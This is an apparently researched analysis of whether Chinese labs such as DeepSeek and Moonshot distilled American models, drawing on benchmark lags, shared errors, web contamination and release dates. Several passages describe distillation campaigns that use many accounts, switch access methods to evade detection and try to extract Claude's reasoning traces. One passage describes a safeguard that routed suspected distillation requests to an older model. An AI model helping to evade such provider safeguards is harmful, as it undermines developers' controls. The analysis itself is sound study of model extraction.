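| Models compared | Questions | Agreement if models guessed at random | Actual agreement |
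| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71, many of them proprietary | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| 349 open models | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair of open models agreed on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. That baseline is easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Good models will also agree on an answer that counts as wrong if the answer key contains a mistake.

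Kim and colleagues then examined why some pairs agreed more than others. Among the open models, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a network design added 7.6. In the smaller group, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. They estimated that if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate on shared errors would be about 13.5 points higher than that of two average models. A follower that catches up with the leader will therefore tend to make more of the leader's mistakes, whether or not it caught up by distillation.

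Convergence doesn't explain every resemblance. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, compared with 97% for two closely related Llama models. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3. A pair that far above the average probably has something more specific in common than the public internet.

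### Giving similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 requests that have no correct answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered every request 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers' meanings using software that converts text into numbers. Two different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

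DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had a similarity score of 0.81, near the top of that range. When asked to advertise phone cases, both wrote phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". This similarity does not by itself show that DeepSeek distilled GPT-4o, because DeepSeek-V3 was slightly closer to Alibaba's Qwen-Max, at 0.82, and the GPT and Qwen models tended to be similar to other companies' models in general. Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause, but suggested shared data or contamination with model-written text.

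Models' answers are similar partly because they respond to the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of such pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains to be explained. But neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river, a comparison people made long before language models existed.

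### How much of the web models have written

A developer that scrapes the web now collects a lot of other models' writing. The best current measurement is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran AI-text detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl's archives between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They used pages from before 2022, almost all of which people wrote, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and collections of text with known authors to estimate how much AI writing the detectors miss.

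This is the share of all pages with a reasonable amount of text. The share among new pages is almost certainly higher, because many older pages date from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues cite research that found a large increase among new English-language pages between 2022 and mid-2025. They also cite the firm Graphite, which found that the share among new English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if the share among new pages stays level, the share of all pages can keep rising as new pages accumulate and old ones disappear.

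The overall share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, which implies it was about 11% at the start of that year, just after DeepSeek released V3. The web data available to train the original V3 and R1 was therefore less contaminated than the data available to a model trained today.

Even now, the figure is weak evidence of how much useful material a student model gets. AI text was most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses, and on English-language and .com pages. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A model might pick up phrases ChatGPT often uses from a small business's home page, but it won't learn much mathematics there. Developers also filter web pages before training on them, so AI text's share of web pages may differ greatly from its share of training text. The detectors don't identify which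 company's model wrote a page, either.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek has acknowledged that OpenAI's text reached one of its models this way. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement describes the training data for V3-Base, the pre-trained model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek wrote that it had used only ordinary web pages and e-books and had not added synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. It did not say how many such answers there were.

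DeepSeek also denied intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the final phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best text. These statements are about V3-Base, so they do not cover the data DeepSeek used to turn it into the finished V3. DeepSeek later reused some of that data to train R1.

DeepSeek's researchers separately told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI models' reasoning examples, according to Scientific American. That leaves open whether it learned from other kinds of answers or from other companies' models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI examples, although attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method suggested that it would not have needed to be.

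Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also finds that DeepSeek did not distinguish between text it had crawled itself and existing datasets, and did not fully explain where it got the data for turning V3 into R1. The first omission matters because someone else may have deliberately filled an existing dataset with model-written answers.

Pre-training text could have contributed to R1's reasoning, since RLVR needs some correct attempts to reward. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, explained to Science News that if the correct answer is among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can make it the top guess. DeepSeek writes in the supplement that V3-Base's mathematics and code data contained many reasoning traces, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. If some of those traces came from OpenAI's models, they contributed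 to R1's reasoning before DeepSeek began training R1.

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. If OpenAI's models had written one in a thousand of them, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the size of R1's entire fine-tuning set. Most of that text would probably have been much less useful than carefully chosen reasoning examples.

Web text better explains why DeepSeek-V3 called itself by another model's name than why Rawat and colleagues found traces of o1 in R1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 only about three months before V3 came out and hid the model's reasoning, so the web can't have contained much of o1's writing by then.

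### Indirect descent through open models

A lab can also learn from a closed American model through an open model, as Thinking Machines may have done through Kimi K2.5. This has become more common as more developers build on Chinese models. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures cited by Sequoia Capital.

Traces of a teacher model can survive several rounds of training. DeepSeek trained two small Qwen models on R1's outputs, and researchers then trained those models further. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examines twelve models made this way and finds that all of them still show R1's influence when compared with the original Qwen models. The researchers who trained the twelve could have done so without querying R1. Similarly, a trace of Claude in an open model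 doesn't show that its developer had a Claude account.

Models can also absorb another model's outputs through datasets, and developers don't always know what is in them. The Allen Institute for AI avoided training Olmo 3 directly on outputs from Meta's Llama models because of their licence. But Hong and colleagues found that Olmo 3's fine-tuning set included prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten for a dataset called Big-Math. The prompts reached Olmo 3 through another dataset, OpenThoughts3, which had taken them from Big-Math. If a lab that publishes its data and tries to avoid another model's outputs can miss this, a lab that doesn't try will probably absorb much more.

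### Whether this counts as distillation

The broad definition of distillation includes training on model-written web text, even when nobody intended to copy a model. But a provider can't prevent this by closing accounts, because the student model's developer doesn't need an account to get the text.

An estimate of how much a lab gained from distillation should separate the model outputs it collected itself from those that reached it indirectly. Suppose a follower trails by 8 months, would trail by 11 if it had never queried American models, and would trail by 13 if no American model's writing had reached it by any route. Distillation in the broad sense, which includes both kinds of output, saved this lab 5 months, but blocking its accounts from the start would have slowed it by only 3.

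American labs also end up training on model-written text. Hong and colleagues report that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had invented, because Anthropic had accidentally scraped Claude 3's outputs from the web. If a Chinese model had repeated them, many people would have taken it as proof of distillation. But a follower probably has more to gain from such text than a leader does, because more of it comes from models stronger than its own.

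### Transcripts of long tasks

Contamination more easily explains a borrowed phrase or name than skill at long agentic tasks, in which a model runs commands and corrects its own errors over dozens of steps. People often publish a chatbot's answers, but they used to publish few complete records of an agent at work. That scarcity would help explain why Moonshot's and MiniMax's requests to Claude concentrated on coding and tool use.

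Anyone can now download such records in bulk. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 sessions in which coding agents worked on public GitHub projects between May 2025 and September 2026. The logs include the agents' visible reasoning, each command and its result. Claude ran 56.4% of the sessions, which at the average of about 46 tool calls per session comes to roughly 16 million calls. Even if Claude made three calls in each reply, the collection would contain over 5 million exchanges, more than the 3.4 million that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February.

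Several other large collections exist. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) uses 143,209 public records of agents based on 117 models. *SWE-Critix* (2026) draws on an open set of 258,000 coding runs by a Qwen model, 155,000 of which produced code that passed its tests. A lab that trained on those runs could learn indirectly from any teacher model whose outputs had shaped the Qwen model.

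A lab is still unlikely to absorb most of this by accident. GitHub's web pages show only abridged versions of the agents' logs, and Richards and colleagues had to use an undocumented interface to get the full ones. Some transcripts are stored in public projects as ordinary text files, which anyone who scrapes GitHub for code might pick up. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) counts 14,789 such sessions up to April 2026, a tiny number compared with the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax.

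Accidental contamination therefore remains a poor explanation for a follower's skill at long tasks, especially in models from 2025, when far fewer transcripts were public. A lab training a model in late 2026 could download hundreds of thousands of public Claude transcripts and deliberately train on them. That would be distillation, but it would not show up in Anthropic's account records.

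## How large the lead is and what the pattern of strengths shows

To estimate how much of a follower's progress came from the outputs of American models, we need to know how far behind it is now, and published estimates of that lag for a single model differ by a factor of four. Suppose distillation gained a lab 3 months. If the lab now trails by 8 months, it would have trailed by 11 without distillation, so distillation closed 27% of the gap. If it trails by only 2 months, it would have trailed by 5, and distillation closed 60% of the gap.

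### Putting many tests on one scale

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Averaging the raw scores would treat a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one. CAISI instead borrowed item response theory from educational testing, which works out from one set of exam results both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are AI models. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

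$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

CAISI then put the models' abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8 months earlier, so CAISI put it 8 months behind.

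On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only 2 months old. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like an American lead, but it committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well.

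Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which were Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The 4-month average lag depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the average lag to 6 months. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take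 about 7 months, which is close to CAISI's figure for V4.

### Public and private tests

Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark and practise for it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a lab can easily raise its public scores by building reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble the test. The lab can do this without seeing the answers, but the skills its model gains might not carry over to other work.

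*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind WeirdML, a private benchmark, compares the lag on nine public tests and eight private ones. For each test, the team set a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the release of the first closed model to reach each score and the release of the first open model to reach it. For example, if OpenAI's o1-preview (released 12 September 2024) was the first closed model to reach a score and DeepSeek's R1 (released 20 January 2025) was the first open one, the lag at that score is 4.3 months.

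By mid-2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Counting only Chinese open models gave almost the same result.

The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and has access to most of its problems, which could have helped its models. But CAISI ran V4 on servers it set up itself, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and still put it 8 months behind. The longer lag is probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar work.

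A follower can catch up on public tests without a teacher by practising for them, but it can also get its practice problems from a teacher. Distillation could therefore explain a large part of a lab's progress on public benchmarks and a smaller part of its progress in general ability.

### The newest figures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a popular index that combines several benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that DeepSeek V4 was 2.2 months behind on this index and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was 6 months older.

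The high scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, led Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute to write a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (flanders-china.be). But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3's lag also depended on the index. The ECI figure in the table is based on a provisional score that scaling01 calculated from the first available results.

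| Model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on another scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2.2 months | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months (ECI) |

The Artificial Analysis index gives a much shorter lag for all three models. Agent tests and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and Chinese labs have concentrated on both. scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

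Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to customers on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The gap may have widened because American companies released stronger models in those six weeks, or because Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates the index.

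*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag in time, putting K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. EconoTimes also gives 93 days and cites the Progress Index, which is separate from the index on which K3.1 Pro scored 55. More specialised tests from the same autumn show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months in cyber security and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. As of late 2026, Chinese models seem to trail by about 3 months on popular combined indexes and by 6 months or more on some harder or less familiar tasks.

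Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at almost 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. The WeirdML team finds that the lag was smallest around the release of R1, a month after V3, and has grown since on both public and private tests. Cloutier and colleagues instead measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of a new kind, which was 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents.

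The unnamed official who told Reuters that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed was assuming that it has. If the WeirdML team is right, the gap has not narrowed overall since early 2025, though distillation could still have kept Chinese models from falling further behind.

### Models that labs have not released

All of these figures compare followers with models that American companies have released or announced. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because the leading labs don't always release their most capable models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, compared with about 155.5 for Kimi K3, and expects a Chinese model to reach 161 around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement.

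Labs can take months to release a model after training it. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. With a 114-day delay, a follower that trails the leader's released models by 5 months could be almost 9 months behind the leader's internal work.

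Comparing internal models shows how far ahead the leading lab is, but released models matter more for distillation, because a follower can't collect answers from an internal model by opening accounts. When the leader delays a release, it also delays when a follower can start learning from that model.

### What uneven strengths could mean

Chinese models are much closer to the American leaders on some tests than on others, which some people see as a sign of distillation. These are some scores from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4. GPT-5.4 mini is a cheaper American model with a similar overall level, 749 to V4's 800.

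| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | no result |

V4 matches Opus 4.6 on science questions and beats it in mathematics, but is far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose test problems are not public. One might expect this pattern if V4 had learned from a teacher model's solutions to familiar kinds of problem, because it would then be able to reproduce those solutions without having the more general ability that produced them.

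The pattern has appeared in other Chinese models. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84% on GPQA, close to GPT-5's 87%, but only 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that GLM-5.2 is four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

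Some of this unevenness comes from the tests. GPQA has become too easy to separate the best models. Even Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench, barely beat GLM-5.2 on GPQA, with 93%. Small errors also matter more near the top of the scale. Opus 4.6's odds of success are 1.9 times V4's on PortBench but only 1.1 times V4's on GPQA. But the standard error on a GPQA score is about 2 points, so the true success rates could plausibly be 93% for Opus 4.6 and 89% for V4. That would make the ratio 1.6, not far from the 1.9 on PortBench.

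GPT-5.4 mini provides an even better reason for caution. Its scores vary across the tests in almost the same way as V4's, with similar results on GPQA, SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench. An American model of similar overall ability is therefore about as uneven, which suggests that PortBench is simply hard for models at this level. The comparison doesn't rule out distillation, though, because developers often distill their small models from their own larger ones, and OpenAI may have done so with GPT-5.4 mini.

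Training aimed at public tests could also produce this pattern, even without a teacher model. It would explain why V4 does worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 than on GPQA. It fits GLM-5.2 less well, because GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public.

CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, gives another explanation. Skills in science and coding may be easier to extract from a teacher, but they are also the most commercially useful. A lab with limited resources could focus on them and neglect abstract puzzles, and its scores would look the same as if it had distilled. CNAS concludes that outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart without the lab's original model and its training data.

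Combining the scores with account records doesn't solve this problem. scaling01 finds Kimi K3's coding comparable to that of the best American models, while early results on FrontierMath put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a 7-month-old model. Anthropic had earlier found that Moonshot's requests to Claude concentrated on coding and tool use. But a company that wants to sell a coding assistant will probably ask Claude about code and also spend much of its own training on code. Those priorities would explain both the requests and the scores, regardless of how much the requests helped, so the overlap doesn't show that K3 is good at coding because Moonshot copied that skill.

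American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a lab that depended on their models' outputs should be weak at it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models, tested with their main safeguards off, gained full control over what code ran in 20 of the tasks on average, and K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. But K3 would also be weak at hacking if Moonshot had never queried an American model and had put its effort into coding assistants instead.

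## Release dates as evidence of dependence

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and within a week the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Release dates are tempting evidence of copying because anyone can look them up. If Chinese models regularly appear a fixed time after American ones of similar ability, the Chinese labs may be waiting for each American model and then training on its outputs.

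A regular lag supports this conclusion only if it is more likely with distillation than without. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the update:

$$\frac{P(\text{dependent}\mid\text{lag})}{P(\text{independent}\mid\text{lag})}=\frac{P(\text{lag}\mid\text{dependent})}{P(\text{lag}\mid\text{independent})}\times\frac{P(\text{dependent})}{P(\text{independent})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of dependent labs and 60% of independent labs would trail by four to eight months. Someone who initially thought a lab was 50% likely to be dependent should raise that to only 57% after seeing such a lag.

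Dates can be much stronger evidence against distillation than for it. A lab cannot train on a model's outputs before it has access to them, so a single date may rule out a particular teacher. Showing that a lab did learn from a teacher nearly always requires other evidence as well.

### What else produces a steady lag

Once a lab has shown that something can be done, others put serious effort into doing it too, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some of them with several times less training compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months for a new training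 run. With some added time to work out the details, a follower could lag by half a year without using distillation.

A constant difference in computing power also produces a constant lag. Suppose a follower has a third of the leader's training compute, both use equally good methods, and both quadruple their compute every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

$$\frac{\log 3}{\log 4}\approx 0.79\ \text{years}$$

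or about 9.5 months, and it will stay 9.5 months behind for as long as both keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI weakly guesses that something like this has happened, with the gap in capability staying roughly constant because the gap in computing power did.

The lag hasn't been very regular, either. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tests. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Better distillation could have shortened the lag, but so could better research or more chips.

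Companies also choose release dates for publicity. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Moonshot announced K3 in the same week that Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI at the World AI Conference. The following weekend, Alibaba announced that it would soon release Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba can't have built a model of that size by copying K3 in a few days, and it may have timed the announcement to get some of the attention.

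An analyst can easily find a short gap between release dates by choosing which two models to compare. If the American companies together released a major model every 40 days, a Chinese lab that picked its dates at random would release its models an average of 20 days after the latest American one.

A better test is whether a follower's release dates move when the leader's do. If the leader postpones a launch by three months, a follower that plans to train on the new model should also slip by about three months, while one that depends on its own research or on a delivery of chips should not. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June, which might have been a small test of this kind, but outsiders don't know when Moonshot originally planned to release K3.

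### R1 after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview 130 days before DeepSeek released R1, which left plenty of time for distillation. Even if DeepSeek had taken all 800,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples from o1, which its own account contradicts, it would have needed only about 6,200 a day, or 1% of the daily rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so DeepSeek could not have copied them by asking ordinary questions. It would have had to get around OpenAI's restrictions or use only the final answers.

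DeepSeek also had time to work out a similar method itself. OpenAI had said publicly that it trained o1 to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek already had V3's pre-trained base, so it could make R1 without another long pre-training run, by post-training alone. Lambert says DeepSeek turned to reasoning models extremely quickly, faster than many American companies did.

The 130 days therefore fit either explanation or a mixture of the two. The possible traces of o1 in R1's outputs are more informative than the dates.

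### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The dates are more useful in K3's case because Fable was available so briefly. Anthropic launched it on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling the model for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Even a fraudulent American account would therefore not have given Moonshot access after that date.

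The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026). Fable came back worldwide on 1 July, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms that date.

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July. Its own post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models tested. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early the next year.

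On 22 July Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to CyberScoop, he said the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, which let it switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had trained its models on GB300 servers, among Nvidia's most advanced, and had either bought them recently or used them through Thailand. If he is right about the servers, they, rather than distillation, could explain some of K3's quick arrival.

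The accusation also mattered for policy. The administration was defending open models that same week, and Axios suggested that distinguishing open development from theft could let the administration act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models.

The next day, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had objected that there was no public evidence of distillation, and that some had pointed to K3's technical innovations. A few days before Kratsios's post, Lambert had argued that K3 was so good that distillation could have contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and that Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. He had met some of the Kimi team in China and admired how they worked.

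K3's quality shows that Moonshot has capable engineers, but it doesn't show what they could have done without a teacher model. Moonshot attributes K3's progress partly to changes in the network's design and to better training data, but that data could include data from Claude.

The 37 days between Fable's launch and K3's announcement are a short time compared with how long it takes to train a large model, so the gap is weak evidence that Moonshot built K3 after seeing Fable. If pre-training took three months, as in Epoch AI's example, and ended on the day of the announcement, it began in mid-April, eight weeks before Fable's launch. It almost certainly began earlier, since Moonshot also had to do post-training and testing. Most of K3's training must have been complete, or nearly so, before any ordinary customer could query Fable.

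### What Moonshot could have collected in 18 days

Fable was available for three days in June and for 15 days in July before the announcement. A useful way to estimate how much Moonshot could have taken in those 18 days is to borrow the rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign, about 640,000 exchanges a day:

$$18 \times 640{,}000 \approx 11.5\ \text{million exchanges}$$

At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the exchanges total 115 to 288 billion tokens. By volume, this is enough for post-training, since Lambert considers 200 billion tokens a reasonable size for a whole fine-tuning set.

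But Moonshot couldn't have trained K3 on answers that arrived on the last evening. According to K3's model card on Hugging Face, one of its tests used a set of tasks as they stood on 9 July, so K3 must have been at or near its final form at some point between then and 16 July. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the last day new answers could still be useful.

| Last useful day | Days of access | Exchanges | Tokens |
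| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 June | 3 | 1.9 million | 19–48 billion |
| 8 July | 11 | 7.0 million | 70–176 billion |
| 15 July | 18 | 11.5 million | 115–288 billion |

Even the three days in June could have supplied about as much text as Olmo 3's whole SFT set of 20 billion tokens.

The assumed rate may well be too high for Moonshot. Alibaba allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts, whereas Anthropic described Moonshot's earlier campaign as using hundreds. At Alibaba's rate, Moonshot would have passed its earlier campaign's total of 3.4 million exchanges in less than six days. But a platform like the one Kratsios described would make a fast start more plausible.

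Some of the answers might not have come from Fable either. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model* (2026) describes a safeguard that passed certain requests, including those that looked like distillation, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Moonshot's own tests on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, such a fallback affected 35% of the tasks given to Fable. If Moonshot lost the same share of its exchanges this way, the 11.5 million would fall to 7.5 million.

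Cost would not have been much of an obstacle. FoxxeLabs gives Fable's price as \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens, so 288 billion tokens would have cost at most \$14.4 million, even if all of them were output.

The tests also show that Moonshot, or someone working for it, ran Fable for a reason other than training. Comparing the two models on SWE-Marathon's 9 July tasks required running Fable on them in the week before the announcement. A provider would see this as a burst of long coding requests connected with Moonshot. Testing alone would not require millions of exchanges, so the volume of requests matters when interpreting such records.

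### Where Fable's answers could have fitted

Fable's outputs came too late to shape the pre-training of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. They would also have been a tiny part of the training data. DeepSeek trained the much smaller V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 288 billion tokens is less than 2% of that. At most, Moonshot could have added some of the June answers to the last phase of pre-training, if it was still running.

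Fable is a more plausible teacher for late post-training. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the technical report describes how Moonshot trained nine specialised models of its own and then distilled them into one. The nine covered general, agentic and coding work, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can safely run programs) during training and evaluation.

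Restarting this whole process with new examples from Fable would have been difficult in the 15 days after 1 July. Adding the examples to the combined model's final training would have been quicker. Moonshot could also have asked Fable to grade K3's attempts or write new problems for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's February post describes distillers using Claude to generate tens of thousands of such tasks, far fewer than 11.5 million exchanges.

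Moonshot built the nine specialised models itself, but they could still have learned from Claude. If Moonshot trained them partly on Claude's outputs, K3 would have inherited some of what they learned.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the model "somewhat distilled" and about six months behind the frontier overall, with its post-training closer to the frontier than its pre-training. This pattern would fit a lab that used Fable late in development, but it would also fit one that was short of chips for pre-training and very good at reinforcement learning.

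The September advisory repeated the claim that Moonshot used Fable's outputs to train K3. The dates allow for this if the agencies mean the last part of training, but they don't support the idea that Moonshot built K3 from the beginning by copying Fable.

### Earlier Claude models had more time

Moonshot had better opportunities to learn from Fable's predecessors than from Fable itself. On 23 February, 143 days before the K3 announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Moonshot had held 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. In a later phase of these exchanges, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. It could have used the results in K3's pre-training or fine-tuning data, or in earlier Kimi models that then helped to train K3.

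K3's outputs hint at the date of some Claude material in its training. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites tests in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the opening words of K3's reply and let the model continue. K3 produced identifiers of particular Claude versions, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so Moonshot had more than seven months to collect that model's outputs before it announced K3.

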